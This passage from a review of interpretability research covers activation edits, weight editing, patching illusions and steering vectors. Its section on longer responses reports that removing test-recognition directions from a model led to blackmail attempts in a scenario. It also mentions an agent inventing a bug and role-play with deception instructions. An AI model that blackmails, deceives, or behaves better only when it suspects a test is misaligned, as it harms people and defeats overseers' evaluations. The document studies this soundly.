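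How far these results support a single shared workspace is less clear. In the same collection of commentaries as Nanda's review, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that the model can report and reason with certain representations more easily than others. They are less sure that these belong to one system. The J-lens selects directions that have large effects on future words, so it would find influential directions even if each one worked through its own mechanism. (Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace that one theory links with consciousness in humans, but take no position on whether models have experiences.)

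### Tasks that a swap leaves unchanged

A swap that changes one use of a fact may have no effect on another. In the Spanish passage described earlier, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answers about the language. The model gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and "Franc" instead of "Peseta" as the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers inserted. Across all eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer about the language and hardly affected the other two tasks.

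*J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact, with the swap disrupting only one. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that the swap changes flexible and the others automatic. The design leaves room for doubt because they edited only the question's tokens, so the activations at the passage's tokens still represented Spanish. The model can attend directly to those tokens when it continues the passage. The unaffected tasks may therefore rely on a different representation, or on the same representation at the unedited tokens.

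A second experiment, on line length, avoids that problem by editing every token. A model continuing text with fixed-width lines has to track how many characters it has written to break the line in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude such passages with three different tasks, then replaced every J-lens concept from 40 to 49 with the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows the results for one passage.

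| Task | Number concepts in the readout | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | No change |
| Give the line's length | At 20 tokens | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 tokens | "F" | "S" |

The results were similar across eleven passages. Numbers appeared most often in the last task, even though the model never outputs a number in that task, presumably because it had to keep the count available for another step. When the model just continues the text, the count isn't in the readout, so the swap has nothing to change. The unaffected line break therefore shows that the model can keep track of length without putting the number in the J-space, not that it ignores a number that is there. Asking about the length puts the number there.

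Other properties of a text behave the same way. When a passage called for an adjective as its next word, Claude predicted one, but "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. When a question before the same passage asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three tokens. Telling the model to imagine that JavaScript code was Python strongly raised "python" in the readout. It barely changed the output of a separate probe for Python code, built from activations with the J-space part removed, though that probe responded strongly to real Python. The instruction seems to have added a label without changing how the model represented the code.

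### Removing the ten strongest directions

All the edits above target a particular concept. To see which tasks need the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the unedited model's ten most likely outputs, since removing it would directly block the answer.

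With the wide band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The words that changed tended to depend on something the model had inferred from the broader context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In that passage, the model still produced a plausible word after the edit, but a more generic one.

In tests on fourteen tasks, the model kept nearly all of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, pick the odd one out, classify sentiment, judge whether a sentence is grammatical and find an answer in a passage. It did much worse than Haiku 4.5, the smaller model, on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, simple ciphers and trivia questions. It kept much more of its ability to solve school maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer straight away. Gurnee and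 colleagues suggest that the written steps replace the intermediate results it would otherwise keep in the J-space.

These results don't fit neatly with the paper's distinction between flexible and automatic tasks. The paper counts recalling a single fact as automatic, but the ablation badly hurt performance on trivia questions, many of which need only one fact. It didn't affect the multiple-choice test, which also depends heavily on factual knowledge. In the tasks that held up, the model selects its answer from a few options or from the text in front of it, while most of the tasks that suffered require it to come up with the words itself. J-lens directions represent words the model may say later, so removing them could interfere with finding the words as well as with reasoning. Sparing ten likely outputs from the ablation may not fully prevent this in a longer answer.

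An experiment that Dehaene and Naccache helped inspire gives the model sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were next to each other. The model has to produce the same word in both cases, so difficulty in finding words can't easily explain the difference.

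### Edits that change longer responses

Most of the swaps change a single prediction. The effect of an edit is harder to interpret in a longer response, because each word the model produces affects the next. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, the released version of Sonnet 4.5 often noted in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

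The obvious interpretation is that recognising the test had kept the model from attempting blackmail. Nanda offers what he calls a boring alternative, in which the edit only stops the model from writing certain words. The rest of the response may then change because the reasoning lacks "this is a test", whatever the model had recognised. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. The figures give this some support. About 52 of the 180 unedited runs didn't mention a test. If that omission were enough to produce blackmail at the rate seen after the edit, roughly four of those runs should have included an attempt.

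Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model summarised transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug, and training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same edit left the original model at 0.25. In a second test, the model played roles with hidden instructions to deceive, and training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 such directions raised it to 0.23, but also raised the original model's score to 0.48. The first result is easier to interpret because the edit changed only the trained model's score. It still faces the same difficulty as the earlier experiments, because a model that has trouble producing words like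 "honest" may be less likely to write an admission.

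## What a successful edit does not prove about storage

When Zahedi and colleagues replaced Texas with California at "Dallas", Gemma usually went on to name Sacramento. This result doesn't establish that the model stores the state at that token and layer, along that direction. The edit might work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, and an edit somewhere else, or along another direction, might work just as well.

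### Knowledge in the weights

An edit to an activation lasts only until the run ends and doesn't change the weights that link Dallas to Texas. Meng and colleagues hoped causal tracing, which restores activations in a noisy run, would also show which weights hold a fact. They used it to choose a layer for their weight-editing method, ROME, which makes a small (rank-one) change to the output matrix of one MLP so that the vector for a subject such as "Space Needle" leads to a different city.

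If tracing finds where a fact is, ROME should work best at the layers with the strongest trace. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, already knew. The measure of success was how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

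ROME's average edit success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Yet for many of these facts, tracing pointed to quite different layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Among edits at layer 6, success had a correlation of −0.13 with trace strength, and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the trace raised this to only 94.8%.

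These percentages slightly exaggerate the point. ROME succeeds at almost every layer, so there is hardly any variation for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects poor results at the last layer. But because an edit works at almost any layer, its success can't show which layer held the fact.

Tracing may also pick out the wrong components. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish the layers that look up a fact about a subject from the later components that turn it into an answer. Methods that only measure effects on the output may favour the later components. To find the lookup layers for 1,567 athletes, the researchers trained probes to predict each athlete's sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to make the model associate some athletes with a different sport.

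In two Gemma models and a Llama model, these edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions than edits at layers chosen by causal tracing. They also lasted longer. When the researchers retrained the edited models on half of the original facts, the other half returned more slowly. So the location of a weight edit seems to matter, but much more for how well the edit survives new questions and retraining than for whether it works on the original prompt.

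Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, test weights more directly. They take a base model and its instruction-tuned version, give both the same input, and copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model. The effect of component $c$ is

$$E(c)=\frac{F(\text{base with tuned weights for }c)-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned})-F(\text{base})}$$

averaged over inputs. Here $F$ is the cosine similarity between the activation at a chosen layer and token and a direction for following the instruction. Copying the component's activation instead of its weights gives a matching score for activation patching.

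The two scores picked out different components. When the instruction was to answer in capital letters, activation patching in Llama 3.2 3B pointed mainly to middle-layer attention heads, while weight patching pointed to early-layer neurons. Removing a few of the top heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons create a signal that the heads then collect and pass on. Tracing backwards from the top 20 heads supports this, since on average weight patching had also found about 35% of the neurons it identified.

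The method can only detect weights that differ between the two models, so it misses knowledge that both already had. The experiments tested formatting instructions, and facts may work differently. Still, the experiments show that a component can be essential to a behaviour during a run even if its own weights are not the source of that behaviour.

### Waking an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way for an edit to succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output by way of three hidden numbers:

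$$x \;\to\; (x,\,0,\,x)\;\to\; 0\cdot h_1+2\,h_2+1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first hidden number varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, and only the third carries the signal.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5. The hidden vectors are (1,0,1) and (5,0,5). Patching only the first number doesn't change the output, and neither does patching only the second, which is zero in both runs. But patching along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines them, changes it. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along this direction, so the edit adds (2,2,0) and gives (3,2,1). The output is then $2\cdot2+1=5$, as if the edit had changed the signal. The size of the edit comes from the difference in the first number, but the output changes because the edit changes the second number, while the third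 stays the same.

An MLP has many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes an internal vector of 3,072 numbers and compresses it to 768 before adding it to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output the position of the repeated name and that heads from layer 9 on use it. The layer 8 MLP is between these two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing.

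The researchers used gradient descent to find the direction that best transferred this position from one prompt to another, once in the MLP's internal vector and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead over the other name each edit removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name leads on average.

| What they copied from the other prompt | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
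|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8% | 124% |
| The amount along the direction found | 47% | 141% |
| The same, without the part that later components ignore | 14% | 128% |

Makelov and colleagues found that editing a single direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than editing the whole vector that contains it. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that can't influence the MLP's output. They could also find a working direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. Everything that earlier layers write at a token has to pass through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass an edit there. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, as most concept swaps and steering methods in the literature already do.

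The same mechanism may explain why ROME works at so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's weight changes with an edit along one direction of the MLP's internal vector. When they removed the part of that direction that can't affect the output, the edit's success score fell below 0.001. So ROME can apparently create a new pathway through an MLP that never stored the fact.

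Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. In their view, a network's ordinary activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. They show this with the same small network. The part of the third hidden number's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. The one direction that carries the signal would therefore fail the test in the last row of the table.

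That counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the 1.8 comes from leaving the vector at its reduced length of 0.45. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and scaling it to that length gives the full 5. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because the network has a single output, only one hidden direction, (0,2,1), affects it, and both directions reduce to that one. The small network illustrates the problem well but can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

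Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The measure in the table can hide this, because a fall in the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves its lead without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, so removing half the lead is a large effect for one component. Wu and colleagues' own runs gave nearly the same figures, 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, so the two groups disagree about interpretation more than about results. Neither interpretation supports the claim that GPT-2 stores the name's position in that MLP.

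### Activations the model would not produce

No input could produce the small network's edited vector, (3,2,1). Concept swaps have a similar problem. After the swap in the Dallas prompt, the activation represents a city called Dallas in California, a combination that almost never comes up in ordinary text. Copying a whole activation from another prompt is less of a problem because that vector did occur in a real run, but the neighbouring activations still come from the original text.

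Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common kinds of edit push activations outside their natural range. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others trigger otherwise dormant pathways or behaviours. By their analysis, any departure that does affect later layers could be harmful. They reduced the problem, though only in simple settings, with a training objective that keeps edited activations close to natural ones along the directions that matter. They had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is hard because nobody knows in advance which edits to a real network succeed for the right reason.

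Ablation can also mislead by making a component seem unimportant. A model that normally depends on the component may still give the right answer without it because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer during factual recall can cause another to compensate in this way. The study found this even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to make the network robust to such removals.

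*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. If a head directly adds 2 points to the answer's score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. Many heads in the later layers showed some repair, though it was rarely complete. It occurred even in the last layer, which has no attention or MLP layers after it.

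The final rescaling could account for that case. Suppose the last activation is (6,8), with length 10, and the first number supports the answer. Rescaled to length one, it contributes 0.6. Removing a head that supplied half of the first number leaves (3,8), with length about 8.5. The rescaled contribution is then about 0.35, instead of the 0.3 it would be if the length were still 10. The remaining parts count for more because the vector is shorter, even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

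### Concepts that are not a single line

Even an edit that works through the usual pathway may provide little evidence about how the model stores the concept. Several transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle. Gao and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues on such circular features, of which months are the other well-known example.

If Monday is at (1,0) and the other days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), and moving from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78). If "one day later" were an ordinary concept direction, adding the same vector to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), should give Friday. The result is (−1.28, 1.22), which is outside the circle and still closer to Thursday than to any other day. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation instead of a fixed vector.

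Swapping one day for another wouldn't reveal whether a model represents the days of the week as a circle or as seven unrelated directions. Subtracting Monday's vector and adding Thursday's produces exactly Thursday's vector in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to test the relations between days, for example by rotating the activation one step and checking whether every answer moves forward by one day.

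Gao and colleagues propose the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis, which keeps the idea that each concept has a fixed direction but drops the assumption that independent concepts are at right angles. For a given prompt, the cylinder's axis is the difference between the prompt's activation and the activation of a version that expresses the target concept. This difference is usually a sum of several concepts whose components perpendicular to the axis cancel.

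For example, the difference (2,0) might be the sum of the target concept (1,1) and another concept (1,−1). The steering vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) are equally close to the axis of this difference, each with a cosine of 0.89. But the first contains three times as much of the target as of the other concept, and the second contains three times as much of the other concept as of the target, so they can have different effects. When there are more concepts than dimensions, many different sums can also give the same axis, so you can't tell from the axis alone which perpendicular component will help.

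The hypothesis makes two main predictions about steering failures. First, the sideways part of a steering vector should make the concept appear at lower strengths but also make the text break down sooner. As predicted, when that part was gradually removed in Gemma 2B, the concept needed higher strengths to appear and the text broke down later. Second, two prompts can need very different steering strengths even when their axes are similar. Across pairs of prompts in the same model, similarity between axes was almost uncorrelated with similarity in the strength required (−0.034).

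Both results fit the hypothesis, but they don't rule out other explanations. Any vector can be split into a part along an axis and a part perpendicular to it, and noise or non-linear later layers could also produce a correlation near zero. Whether or not the hypothesis is true, if a steering vector fails on one prompt, the direction may still represent the concept, and a better estimate of the direction may not help.

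### Other directions and other places

Different directions can have the same effect on a model's outputs, and the hundreds of orthogonal "write code" vectors mentioned earlier are an extreme case. If later layers ignore some direction $u$, then adding $v$ and adding $v+u$ have the same effect, so no experiment on outputs can show which is the concept's "real" direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that orthogonal perturbations, other extraction methods and varied test prompts all failed to distinguish directions that behave alike, although steering still worked reliably. The study leaves open whether further requirements, such as sparsity, would narrow the choice to one direction.

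A direction may change when the model is trained further. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. In each version, a single direction separated reasoning questions from factual ones almost perfectly, but the two directions had a cosine of only about 0.45. The comparison involved no edits, and a classifier using only the questions' vocabulary was 96% accurate, so the directions may track wording more than reasoning.

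The location of a successful edit is no more unique than its direction. Wang and Veitch (2025) found this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* when they revisited a well-known experiment on truthfulness. The original researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, then added difference-of-means vectors to those heads' outputs, which made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and, as a control, added vectors computed in the same way to 16 random heads. The control worked much worse ($p = 1.6\times10^{-8}$), which by the usual standards is excellent evidence that the chosen heads are special.

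They then looked for the best possible edit at each location by training it to favour truthful answers over false ones, instead of taking a difference of means. At the 16 chosen heads, the trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning all the attention layers with the same objective, but it often did just as well at 16 random heads. When they edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, five of the edits matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had stood out in the probes.

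This is strong evidence against inferring a location from a trained edit, because training can add a new behaviour at almost any place that influences the output. It is weaker evidence against inferring a location from a swap between J-lens directions, because those directions were not fitted to the answer being tested. Truthfulness is also a broad trait that many heads could plausibly affect, whereas information about which state contains Dallas has to move from one token to another.

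### What makes a direction usable for control

Success also depends on the surrounding text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of an edit into three factors. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. For a small push $v$ at an activation $h$, this probability changes by approximately

$$\sigma_p(J_h v)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{corr}_p(r_c,\,J_h v)$$

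Here $J_h v$ lists the resulting changes in all token scores, and $r_c$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the push affects the output in any way. The second, responsiveness, is how much room the text leaves for the concept. If the concept's tokens have a total probability $P$, responsiveness is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 0.5 when $P$ is one half and 0.03 when $P$ is one in a thousand. The third, alignment, is whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

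Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Only a few dozen directions at a time, about 1% of the dimensions, had much capacity, and these directions changed with the text. Difference-of-means vectors had 90% more capacity than random directions, and probe directions had 38% more. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that an edit added went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%. The direction that best promoted a given concept also varied between texts. In most of the models, the best directions for two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

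An edit needed all three factors: capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Low capacity reduced its effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while with low alignment, pushing along a concept's own direction could suppress the concept. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push along the "green" direction has the most capacity at the final token, but its alignment there is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at "green" therefore raises the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as pushing at the final token, even though the word is seven tokens earlier. The correct answer is "blue", so the larger effect shows where the answer "green" is easiest to promote, but doesn't show which box the model represents as green.

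The factors also help explain why good detectors can be poor editing tools. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the directions with the most capacity, median steering scores improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4%. Much of an ordinary probe's direction evidently helps it detect the concept without affecting the output.

### Controls that strengthen the inference

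The most common control is a random direction of the same length, added at the same tokens and layer. If it also changes the answer, the original edit is probably just disturbing the model. Passing this test is only weak evidence, since random directions tend to have little effect. A direction for an unrelated concept is a stricter control. If the original edit is optimised, the control must be optimised too. Wang and Veitch found a large difference between editing chosen heads and random ones, but it largely disappeared once they trained the edits at both.

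Copying the whole activation from another prompt gives a rough ceiling on what a concept edit at the same place should achieve. If the whole copy changes the answer and the concept edit doesn't, the information is there in a form that the direction misses. An edit that works where the whole copy fails is a warning. The MLP direction, for example, removed 47% of the correct name's lead, while copying the whole vector removed none. A small excess over the whole copy is less worrying. The residual-stream direction removed 141% of the lead, compared with 124% for the whole copy, and it passed the other checks.

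Holding parts of the model fixed shows which components an edit acts through. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they kept the J-space part of an activation constant during a swap. Guo and colleagues used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, to find the MLP layers that provide input to the components producing the answer. Fixing the later layers' outputs at their original values also prevents them from compensating for an ablation. But the frozen components' outputs then no longer match their inputs, which is another combination of activations that the model would not produce.

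Testing an edit on new prompts shows whether it can do more than produce one answer. Makelov and colleagues fitted their directions for the name task on one set of sentences and tested them on others with different names, objects and wording. But for factual recall, they fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce the one answer it was trained on. The most informative new prompts contain a different question about the same concept. For example, Gurnee and colleagues used one swap of France for China to change the answers about capital, language and continent.
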